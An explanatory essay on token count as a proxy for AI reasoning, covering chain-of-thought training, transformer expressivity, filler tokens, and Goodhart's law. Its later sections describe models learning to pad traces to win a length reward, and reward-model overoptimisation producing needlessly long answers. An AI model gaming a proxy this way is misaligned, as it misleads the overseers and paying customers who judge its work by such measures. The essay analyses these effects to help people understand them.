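# Token count as a measure of AI reasoning, and what happens when length is optimised

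## Reasoning tokens, and how their number came to stand for thought

Large language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Many of today's models write out their working before they answer a question. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long trace before answering. A trace's length is the number of tokens in it, and OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per answer in its guide for developers.

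Researchers, companies and customers widely treat the number of reasoning tokens as a sign of how hard, or how well, a model has reasoned. Some evidence supports this. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of Qwen-4B, a small Chinese model, with its thinking mode on and off and everything else the same. The model averaged 8,728 tokens and got 77.1% of answers right with the mode on, compared with 1,943 tokens and 53.0% with it off. The test doesn't show whether the model needed all the extra tokens, or whether training it to write 15,000 would help any further.

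Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning in the everyday sense as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) warns against taking the technical term literally, since it means only that the model outputs an intermediate trace that works through the task step by step. This definition leaves open whether the steps follow from one another and whether the answer depends on them.

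### How a model learns to write a trace

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The developer collects questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a program can verify. The model attempts them, and training reinforces the attempts that come out right. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its first reasoning models, gives the details for a version named R1-Zero. For each question the model writes 16 solutions. A program awards each one a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the working and the answer inside the required tags. The training algorithm then scores every solution against its group:

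$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the total reward of solution $i$, and $A_i$ is its "advantage". Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and solutions with a negative advantage less probable. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and all 16 have the right format, each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

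The reward has no term for length or for the content of the working. The whole solution gets a single score, so a rambling trace that ends in the right number gets the same reward as a concise one.

### The same sum in 30 tokens and in 300

A shop has 23 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 40 pencils. How many pencils are left? A model could write this trace, which takes about 30 tokens:

> There are 23 × 12 = 276 pencils. Selling 40 leaves 276 − 40 = 236. The answer is 236.

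It could also write this one, in a style familiar from real reasoning models, which takes about 300:

> Okay, let me think about this carefully. The shop has 23 boxes, and each box has 12 pencils in it. So the first thing to work out is the total number of pencils. Let me restate that: 23 boxes, 12 pencils per box. I need to multiply. 23 × 12 = 276. Wait, let me double-check that. 20 × 12 = 240, and 3 × 12 = 36, and 240 + 36 = 276. Yes, 276. So there are 276 pencils in total before any are sold. Now, the shop sells 40 pencils. Selling means that the pencils leave the shop, so I should subtract and not add. Hmm, is the question asking how many were sold or how many are left? It asks how many are left. Okay, so subtraction is right. 276 − 40 = 236. Wait, let me make sure I have read the question correctly. 23 boxes, 12 pencils in each, 40 sold. Yes, that matches what I have. So the number of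 pencils left is 236. Let me just confirm once more: 236 pencils are left. That seems reasonable, since it is less than 276. Before I answer, let me go over the whole thing one last time. I multiplied the boxes by the pencils per box, and then I took away the ones that were sold. The answer is 236.

Both traces contain the multiplication and the subtraction. Most of what the longer one adds is padding, tokens that one could remove without changing the answer or its chance of being right. The passage that splits 23 × 12 into 240 and 36 is harder to classify. In this run it confirms an already correct figure, so deleting it would not change the answer. But over a thousand runs the first multiplication might go wrong a few times, and the check would catch some of those errors. To find out whether such a passage is padding, one would have to compare many runs with and without it, because a single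 trace can't show this.

Real models can differ by more than a factor of ten in how many reasoning tokens they use on the same problem. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two commercial models a probability problem from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians. GPT-5.2 used 461 tokens in its trace and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, though both reached the correct answer by a similar method. When they sent the same query repeatedly to one model, the trace length varied by a factor of up to 9.7. A token count therefore depends partly on the model's usual trace length and partly on chance.

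### Four things that "thinking more" can mean

People who say that a model "thought more" about a question may be referring to length, compute, reasoning depth or reasoning quality. Reasoning depth is the number of dependent steps that a trace carries out towards its answer, not the number of layers in the network, which engineers also call depth. In the pencil sum, the second trace is ten times as long as the first, but both have a reasoning depth of two, because the subtraction needs the result of the multiplication.

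Compute is the amount of calculation the hardware performs. It rises with length, since the network runs again for each new token, but a token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model. A developer can also use more compute without lengthening any trace, by having the model attempt each problem many times. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports that the model solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

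Reasoning quality is the degree to which the steps are correct, necessary and responsible for the answer. Final accuracy is only a partial sign of it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) read 50 traces that reached the right answer to school word problems and found that two had done so by coincidence. Of 50 traces that reached a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct, with only a minor mistake such as an arithmetic slip or one missing step.

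Length became the usual stand-in mostly because it is convenient. Software can count it exactly for any model and any question, providers can charge for it, and users can ask for more or less of it. To judge depth or quality, someone has to read the trace and work out which steps the answer relied on, and outsiders often can't read it at all. In 2024 OpenAI decided not to show users o1's raw traces and offered a model-written summary instead. Its current developer interface still hides the reasoning text but reports the exact number of reasoning tokens, so customers have little else to go on when judging how much work went into an answer.

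### How length became a sign of thought

The association between token count and reasoning goes back to a prompting technique. Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked examples, with their steps written out, before a question and found that large models then wrote out steps of their own. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this more than doubled the success rate of the largest models. On single-step problems it gave little or no gain and sometimes lowered the success rate. They saw it as an advantage that a model could devote more computation to problems with more steps, an early form of the later view that length measures reasoning.

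"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also tested whether extra tokens alone improve answers. Models were prompted to write only a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. They did about as well as when they answered with no working. Prompts with terser worked examples still beat plain prompting by a large margin. This suggests that the gains in 2022 came from the content of the steps, though the test doesn't prove that contentless tokens are useless in general, because the models had no practice in using dots.

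With o1, OpenAI trained a model to produce the reasoning traces that users had previously prompted for. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, described the model as applying "let's think step by step" both in training and in use. OpenAI reported that performance improved with "more time spent thinking (test-time compute)", and compared o1 to a person who thinks for a long time before answering a difficult question. Its graph plots AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains required multiplying the compute repeatedly. Neither axis shows tokens, but OpenAI's wording had already linked thinking with time and compute, and to someone watching a single trace scroll past, all three appear as length.

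DeepSeek then explicitly linked response length to thinking. One graph in *DeepSeek-R1* shows R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rising from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Another shows its average response length increasing over the same period, and the caption describes this as the model learning to solve problems "with more thinking time". The reward covered only correctness and format, so the responses appeared to have grown longer because the extra length helped the model solve problems.

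The two graphs are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Both show change by training step, but accuracy was measured on AIME problems and length on the training questions. Anything else that rose steadily during training would have matched the accuracy curve about as well. The closest thing to an experiment in the graphs is at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both curves jumped. Longer reasoning could explain the jump in accuracy, but so could the old limit having cut off some solutions before they reached an answer. Part of the growth in length may also come from the training algorithm itself, an explanation that other researchers later pursued.

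### Length as depth and length as cost in 2026

Effort settings, which let users ask a model to reason more or less, are now standard. Raschka counts five or six levels for each size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The documentation for these settings describes them in terms of both tokens and thought. Anthropic's *Effort* introduces its parameter as a way to control how many tokens Claude models use, and a few lines later recommends it for controlling "thinking depth". Claude reasons "with no constraints on thinking depth" at the top level, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. OpenAI describes its setting as guiding the model on "how much to think". Anthropic does add that effort is a behavioural signal, not a strict token budget, and that gains at the highest levels are uneven.

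Models are also priced by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, even when they are hidden. At the GPT-6 Astra rate, the short pencil trace would cost 0.15 cents and the long one 1.5 cents, though both reach the same answer.

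Some writers treat the tokens that customers pay for as thought. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market, suggests that prices may increasingly reflect "allocated cognitive time". *Token Arena* (2026), which measures the energy use of AI services, goes further and calls each token "a discrete step of reasoning, perception, or recall". It acknowledges that a token from a strong model carries more information than one from a weak model. But tokens within a single trace are just as unequal. "Okay" and "Hmm", for example, seem to contribute little to the pencil sum.

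Token count is also used to measure waste. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) proposes a score that divides the accuracy gained from reasoning, in percentage points, by the factor by which token use increased. The Qwen-4B test, which gained 24.1 points using 4.5 times the tokens, would score about 5.4. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra learned in training to complete tasks in fewer tokens. Customers now push length up by choosing a higher effort setting, while developers push it down to make answers cheaper.

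### Goodhart's law

In all these uses, length is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. The best-known warning about proxies comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the popular version in 1997, writing about the auditing of universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

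The original wording suits reasoning tokens better. It is about a relation between two quantities, here the tendency of longer traces to go with better answers. In that wording the relation tends to collapse under optimisation pressure, so it may sometimes hold. Optimisation pressure is any process that favours outputs scoring higher on some quantity. Developers apply it to length when they reward long traces in training or pick the longest of several samples, and users apply it when they tell the model to keep going. Both can push for short traces in the same ways. Optimisation pressure can break the relation in more than one way, and a proxy that holds under light pressure may fail when the pressure is heavier.

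A proxy may therefore describe a system well but be a poor target for changing it. A thermometer can detect a fever, but cooling the thermometer does nothing for the patient. Evidence that long traces accompanied correct answers, in a model that nobody had pushed towards length, supports using token count to describe reasoning but tells us little about using it as a target. Penalising length is also risky. It might remove only the padding from the pencil trace, or it might remove the one check that occasionally caught a mistake, and the token count would fall in either case.

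## What extra tokens let a transformer compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many steps they can carry out one after another in a single pass. When the model writes a token and reads it back, it can continue from where the stack ended. Computer scientists have proved how much this adds, and their theorems are the best theoretical reason to connect length with reasoning. But the theorems only establish what a trace of a given length makes possible, not what a trained model does with that length.

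### Why one pass is not enough

A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers, and every layer updates these lists. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a small network then processes the result. The layer does this for all tokens at the same time, so a longer input means more work per layer but not more steps in sequence. In a network with 60 layers, information can go through 60 rounds of processing before the answer comes out, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

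Suppose a text describes a series of shuffles of five cups in a row, and a model has to say where each cup ends up. If the model answers immediately, it has to combine all the shuffles inside its layers. It could merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs and then merge the results, which takes three rounds for 8 shuffles and about ten for 1,000. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, and the model has a fixed number of layers. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, every fixed network fails once the list is long enough.

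With a trace, the model can write down the order of the cups after the first shuffle. On its next pass, it takes that order as input to its first layer and has only one more shuffle to apply. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A thousand shuffles then take about a thousand passes, each applying one shuffle.

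They tested the idea by training small transformers on shuffles of five objects. Some models learned to write the order after each shuffle and read it back. Others were trained to produce the same partial orders but couldn't read the earlier ones back. Only the first group learned the task well. The second mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. Adding numbers modulo 7 is easy to do in parallel, and even models with few layers managed it at reasonable input lengths without reading anything back. Writing out intermediate results helped most when one step depended on the result of another.

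### How power grows with the number of steps

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer can solve when the number of tokens it may write grows at different rates with the input length, $n$. The last column of the table gives a sense of scale.

| Tokens written | What the transformer can solve | For $n$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
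| None | Only highly parallel problems, a class named TC⁰ | 0 |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best | about 10 |
| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can track, such as the cups | about 1,000 |
| About $n^2$ | Whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets | about 1,000,000 |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | varies |

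The proofs work by building a transformer that imitates a simpler machine. To imitate a machine with a fixed number of states, the transformer writes the current state as a token, then reads that token with the next input symbol and writes the next state. To imitate a general computer, it writes each change to the memory and reconstructs the contents when it needs them. Li and colleagues have a similar result for circuits, in which each token holds the output of one logic gate, so $T$ tokens are enough to run any circuit with $T$ gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a trace inside TC⁰, and that traces take them beyond it.

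The limits on short traces transfer to real models much better than the positive results do. The limits hold for every transformer of the kind studied, however it is trained, though some depend on unproved conjectures. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, which, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, doesn't directly imply that training would find them. Their constructions also use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture, and Li and colleagues allow different weights for every input length. A trace that is too short can therefore rule out a correct general method for a problem, but a long trace doesn't guarantee that the model is using one. For example, the theorem for linear length would still apply to a model that filled a thousand tokens by restating the question.

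The theorems also describe how the number of tokens needed grows with problem size, so we can't use them to calculate how many tokens a particular competition problem needs. A network with many layers can do several dependent steps in one pass, so it may need to write very little on a small problem.

A developer can also give a transformer more sequential steps by running the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything, so the model might reason through many steps with a token count of zero. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a written trace allows, in the same number of iterations.

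### What a row of dots can do

Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that a row of dots before the answer gave no benefit, and Li and colleagues' theory offers an explanation. Because the dots are the same whatever the model has just computed, writing one carries no result from the top layer back to the bottom, so the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps. But each dot adds a position where the layers run, and these extra positions could do useful work in parallel.

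Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a model can learn to use extra tokens this way. They trained transformers with only four layers and 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to decide whether a list of short digit strings contains three whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. The answer is yes for the list 01, 10, 73, 27, because in the last three strings the first digits add up to 10 and so do the second digits. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, models that answered immediately were right 66% of the time, which is close to chance. Models with a row of dots before the answer were right every time, after a fifth as many training steps.

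The model can solve the puzzle by adding a different pair of strings at each dot. In the next layer, it searches at each dot for a third string that would bring that pair's sum to zero. At the final position, it checks whether any dot has found one. Twelve strings form 66 pairs, and no pair depends on another's result, so a few layers are enough to process them all in parallel.

To check whether the model was really using the dots for this kind of computation, Pfau and colleagues retrained only the last attention layer of a trained model to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose as they allowed more dots, reaching 98% with about 60% of the original number. On easier puzzles that a model could solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough.

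Their second task used more natural filler, mostly the question repeated back, much like the restatements in the long pencil trace. The model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but the strings were encoded in a way that only the last input token specified. The best of five runs scored 93.6% with filler, compared with 78.7% with an immediate answer and 95.1% with a meaningful trace.

Models don't easily learn to use filler dots for computation. In the successful 3SUM runs, half of the training examples had dots and the other half had written traces that went through the pair sums in a fixed order. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, on a longer version of the puzzle, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately. They also tried traces closer to human working, in which later steps depended on earlier results. In eight of nine runs, the model didn't learn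 to use dots from these. Ordinary written reasoning is mostly of this dependent kind, so training on it may be a poor way to teach hidden parallel computation. Tests in 2023 found no benefit from filler in Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but those models are several generations old, so the results are poor evidence about current ones.

Even with ideal training, a transformer with any polynomial number of dots stays inside TC⁰, so dots can't make up for a missing trace on the cup problem if the usual conjectures hold. London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that contentless tokens still let a transformer with a fixed number of layers compute functions it otherwise couldn't. In one of their settings, they let it compute every function in TC⁰.

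How much dots help on a given problem depends on the network. One example is parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of ones. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) covers networks in which each attention unit reads a single position. For these networks, a meaningful trace for parity has to grow in proportion to the input, and a trace made of dots has to grow faster than any polynomial. In the paper's experiments, dots also didn't extend the input lengths at which a transformer learned parity. However, London and Kanade got two-layer transformers to learn parity with pause tokens, and these models appeared unable to learn it without them. The two theoretical results don't contradict each other, because ordinary attention can average over many positions, which makes counting easier. The difference between the experiments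 is harder to explain, but is probably due to training set-ups and input lengths.

Text with no content can still improve a model's performance, and is then not padding. Removing Pfau and colleagues' dots makes the model perform worse, so the number of tokens matters to the result even though someone reading the trace would find no reasoning in it.

### Why accuracy can fall as steps multiply

The expressivity theorems assume that the model carries out every step correctly. Real models make mistakes, and a longer chain has more places to make them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When More Is Less*, built a simple model of this trade-off, which predicts that accuracy first rises with the number of steps and then falls.

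The task is a sum with $T$ additions, which the model splits into $N$ equal steps. At each step two things can go wrong. The model can write down the wrong sub-problem, with probability $T/C$, where $C$ stands for the hardest task its training prepared it for. Or it can get the sub-problem's answer wrong, with probability $T/(NM)$, where $M$ measures how many additions it can handle in one go. More steps make this second error rarer, because each step contains fewer additions. The final answer is right only if every step is right, which gives

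$$A(N) = \alpha\left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $N$. Set it to 1, and take 12 additions, $M = 12$ and $C = 240$. The chance of writing down the wrong sub-problem is then 5% at every step. With two steps of six additions, each answer is wrong half the time, so a step succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and both succeed with probability 0.475², or 22.6%. With four steps of three additions, a step succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125, and all four succeed 25.8% of the time. With twelve steps of one addition each, a single step is much safer, at 0.871, but twelve in a row succeed only 19.0% of the time.

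The same calculation for a stronger model (twice the $M$) and a harder task (twice the $T$) gives these accuracies, counting an error rate of 1 or more as certain failure:

| Steps | 12 additions, $M$ = 12 | 12 additions, $M$ = 24 | 24 additions, $M$ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 22.6% | **50.8%** | 0% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 49.6% | 2.7% |
| 4 | **25.8%** | 47.7% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 24.6% | 43.6% | **4.7%** |
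| 12 | 19.0% | 32.4% | 3.2% |

The best number of steps falls from four to two for the stronger model and rises to six for the harder task. Wu and colleagues prove that both shifts hold in general for this formula, and that harder tasks also favour bigger steps. In the example, the best step size rises from three additions to four when the task doubles in size.

Accuracy falls on the right-hand side only because each step carries a risk of error, however small the step is. If this 5% error were zero, splitting the first task further would always help, and accuracy would keep rising towards 37%. Wu and colleagues have some evidence for assuming that the risk doesn't shrink with the step. In their trained models, the loss on writing down a sub-problem differed by a factor of only about three between the smallest and largest steps, while the loss on answering it differed by a factor of about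 10,000. The exact formulas matter less, since accuracy still goes to zero for extremely long chains under much looser assumptions about how errors vary.

I would put less trust in the other assumption, that nothing ever repairs a mistake.

Reasoning models often check their work and backtrack, and Wu and colleagues treat this as just another way of dividing up the task. In the long pencil trace, the second multiplication gives the model a chance to catch an error in the first. In the formula, however, this extra step can only make the other steps smaller or add a new risk of error. The theory therefore fits a fixed sequence of sub-problems better than it fits a trace with many corrections.

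The controlled experiments match the theory closely, partly because their task has the same structure. Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models, with five to nine layers, on sums of 12 to 80 additions in which only the last digit counted. Each training solution did a fixed number of additions per step, from 1 to 12, and a special token set the step size, so they could vary the number of steps without changing the problem. A six-layer model showed the inverted U on sums of 16, 24 and 32 additions, and the peak moved towards more steps as the sums got longer. Models with more layers did best with fewer steps. On sums of 24 additions, one model got 96% right with 5 steps and 68% with 24. A six-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length beat a nine-layer model trained on a mixture of lengths.

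Length here means the number of steps. For their tests on ordinary language models, Wu and colleagues counted lines of working. They rejected token counts as "neither rigorous nor meaningful" because a model may use fewer tokens per step as it takes more steps. A curve that is an inverted U when plotted against steps doesn't have to be one when plotted against tokens. For example, a model that pads every step with "let me restate that" would use more tokens without taking more steps.

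Other work supports the general pattern. In Wu and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, the best length fell from 14 steps for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 4 for the largest. *Critical Thinking* (2025) finds a separate best length for each pairing of model and task. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) derives the same two shifts from a different theory, based on underfitting and overfitting, and reports them in trained models. The best length also varies with training. In *Critical Thinking*, it was higher for models trained by reinforcement learning to write traces than for models without that training.

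### Logic problems where direct answers won

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026), a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, found that traces sometimes help less on long proofs than on short ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if traces matter most for problems with many dependent steps. The study uses a dataset of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each statement comes with a proof, which a computer can check, that it is true or false.

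They fine-tuned models from three families (Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3), training one version to write the proof and then the verdict, and another to give the verdict immediately. Training used statements with proofs up to the median length, and the tests used statements with longer proofs. The statements came in four groups that differed in depth (the number of proof steps) and breadth (the number of different statements of a given size).

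The models that wrote proofs usually did better on the two broad and mostly shallow groups, especially the larger models, but those that answered directly did better on the two narrow groups. The gap reached 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on the deepest group, which consists of variations on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole). Proofs of these statements can be exponentially long.

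This is consistent with the expressivity theorems. The study measures depth as the number of steps a particular proof search takes, including dead ends, but judging whether a statement is true may take far fewer. One of the narrow groups of statements only requires checking whether a given proposition appears in a list. Within a narrow group, a model may also find a pattern that shows whether a statement is true without any proof. The theorems also concern what a transformer could do with some set of weights, whereas the tests measured whether models could go beyond the lengths they had trained on.

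The cause of the failures is less certain. The Kempner Institute's November 2026 summary suggests dilution, meaning that a long trace spreads the relevant information over too many tokens. Tong and colleagues derived that explanation from a much simpler task, in which a one-layer transformer decides whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. On that task, making the network four times as wide let direct models handle chains four times as long, but let models with traces handle chains only twice as long. However, as the number of separate chains grew, direct models got worse at distances they hadn't trained on, while models with traces didn't.

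On the logic problems, failure to finish seems a more likely cause of the errors. The models that wrote proofs tended to make fewer wrong true-or-false judgements, but on deep problems they often never finished, so they gave no verdict. Tong and colleagues also found that a correct verdict didn't always come with a valid proof. All their models learned by imitating fixed formal proofs. The study didn't test reinforcement learning, which lets a model shape its own traces and might teach it to stop sooner or find a shorter route.

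## Why a correlation with quality can fail once length is optimised

Even if a model's longer traces tend to be its better ones, that alone doesn't justify training it to write longer ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risks from AI, puts the gap formally. If $M$ is a measurable proxy and $V$ is the goal, then

$$\text{Corr}(M, V) > 0 \quad\not\Rightarrow\quad \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi[M] \subseteq \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi[V]$$

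where $\pi$ ranges over the behaviours that training could produce. The left-hand side describes the traces the model writes now. The right-hand side concerns the traces it would write once training had pushed $M$ as high as it can go, and those may look nothing like the original sample.

### Four ways the link can break

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

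Regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect proxy. In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy value selects partly for the goal and partly for the noise. The longest of several traces probably contains both more real working and more restatement than the others, so its length overstates the gain. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether Goodhart's original law was about this effect. The doubt seems fair, since a proxy with only this flaw is still worth optimising.

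In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the system far outside the range in which anyone measured the relationship. The measured relationship may have been too simple. Wu and colleagues' accuracy curve rises before it falls, so a researcher who saw only the rising part could fit a straight line and expect extra steps to help indefinitely. Or a different process may take over at the extreme, as when the wind exceeds the speed that an instrument can register. A correlation measured on traces of 500 to 8,000 tokens is weak evidence about traces that fill a 60,000-token limit by repeating the same steps. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, calls this variety "especially scary" because the change in behaviour is sharp and often comes with little or no warning.

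Causal Goodhart occurs when someone directly changes a proxy that doesn't cause the goal. Suppose a model writes about 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% right, and writes about 5,000 on hard questions and gets 40% right. Difficulty causes both the length and the errors, so studies of real models have to control for it. Cutting every trace to 1,000 tokens wouldn't make the hard questions easier, and might remove working the model needs to answer them. Lengthening traces can fail for the same reason. If a model writes more when it has found a promising approach, its longer traces will be better, but telling it to write more won't supply the approach. Manheim and Garrabrant call the crudest case metric manipulation, as when a teacher improves the class's grades by altering them.

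Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as an agent who raises the metric by changing one of its causes that had been constant or unnoticed. In training on a length reward, padding is such a cause. Reinforcement makes whatever earned the reward more probable, so the model can learn to pad without intending to deceive. A company that bills by the token also has a financial reason to prefer long traces if its customers treat length as a sign of thought. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and here it covers both a training algorithm and a business.

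### An example with useful tokens and padding

Let the length of a trace be the number of useful tokens, $U$, plus the number of padding tokens, $P$. Suppose that across many answers to one question $U$ has a standard deviation of 300, $P$ has a standard deviation of 100, and the two are independent. Their variances then add up to 100,000, which gives length a standard deviation of about 316, and

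$$\text{Corr}(L, U) = \frac{300}{316} \approx 0.95, \qquad \frac{\text{Var}(U)}{\text{Var}(U)+\text{Var}(P)} = \frac{90{,}000}{100{,}000} = 0.9$$

The second figure is the share of any extra length that we should expect to be useful, so selecting traces 100 tokens longer than average gives us about 90 extra useful tokens. Now suppose training makes padding far more variable, with a standard deviation of 900, and leaves the useful tokens unchanged.

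| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of padding | 100 | 900 |
| Standard deviation of length | 316 | 949 |
| Correlation of length with useful tokens | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Useful tokens per 100 extra tokens | 90 | 10 |
| Extra tokens in the longest of 16 traces | 558 | 1,675 |
| Useful tokens among them | 503 | 168 |

After training, picking the longest of 16 traces adds three times as much length as it did before, but a third as much working. Both columns show regressional Goodhart. The change between them is closer to the cobra bounty, because the model has learned to use an easy source of length that barely varied before training.

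The calculation assumes normal distributions, the case for which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the formula. It also assumes that more useful tokens mean better reasoning, and that we choose among existing traces rather than force new ones to be longer. It takes as given that training makes padding more variable. If training instead added exactly 1,000 tokens of padding to every trace, the correlation would stay at 0.95 and the share at 0.9, though none of the added length would be useful. Finding the same correlation after training therefore wouldn't show that the model was reasoning more.

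Independence matters most. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the case in which the goal and the noise are correlated, and the useful share becomes

$$\frac{\text{Var}(U)+\text{Cov}(U,P)}{\text{Var}(U)+\text{Var}(P)+2\,\text{Cov}(U,P)}$$

Padding might replace useful tokens, for example under a token limit. If the two have a correlation of −0.5, the share is 1.07 before training and −0.07 after it. Responses selected to be 100 tokens longer would then have about 7 fewer useful tokens. The sign can flip only if padding varies more than useful tokens do. A length proxy could therefore work well until training made padding the main source of variation.

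### What happened with reward models

The best-measured precedent comes from reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use their scores as a reward when they train chat models. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and it compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against one of the proxies and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

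They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score changes the model itself. Either way the proxy score went on climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the outputs had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $d$ as its square root, these formulas fitted the gold score:

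$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Under the formulas, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score declined less as optimisation increased.

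Best-of-$n$ selection stays close to the original model because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, reaching about 6 at 1,000 samples. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further because each update builds on the last. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. It took much more divergence to improve or damage the gold score by training than by selection. But when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more similar, and training reached a higher peak. Their results therefore don't show that training against a proxy is always worse than selecting by it.

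Picking the longest of 16 traces can only return something the model would have written anyway, but training it to write longer traces can make it often pad in ways that were previously too rare to appear in any sample.

Simple noise can't explain the falling part of the curves, because the useful share in the formula is always positive. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, and illustrate it with length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model would learn to prefer length even beyond the point where it helps. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. These were ordinary answers to users' requests, not reasoning traces.

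*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve, with GPT-4 as the judge, for methods that train a language model directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but didn't remove the decline, and may have made it worse, so length was not the only problem.

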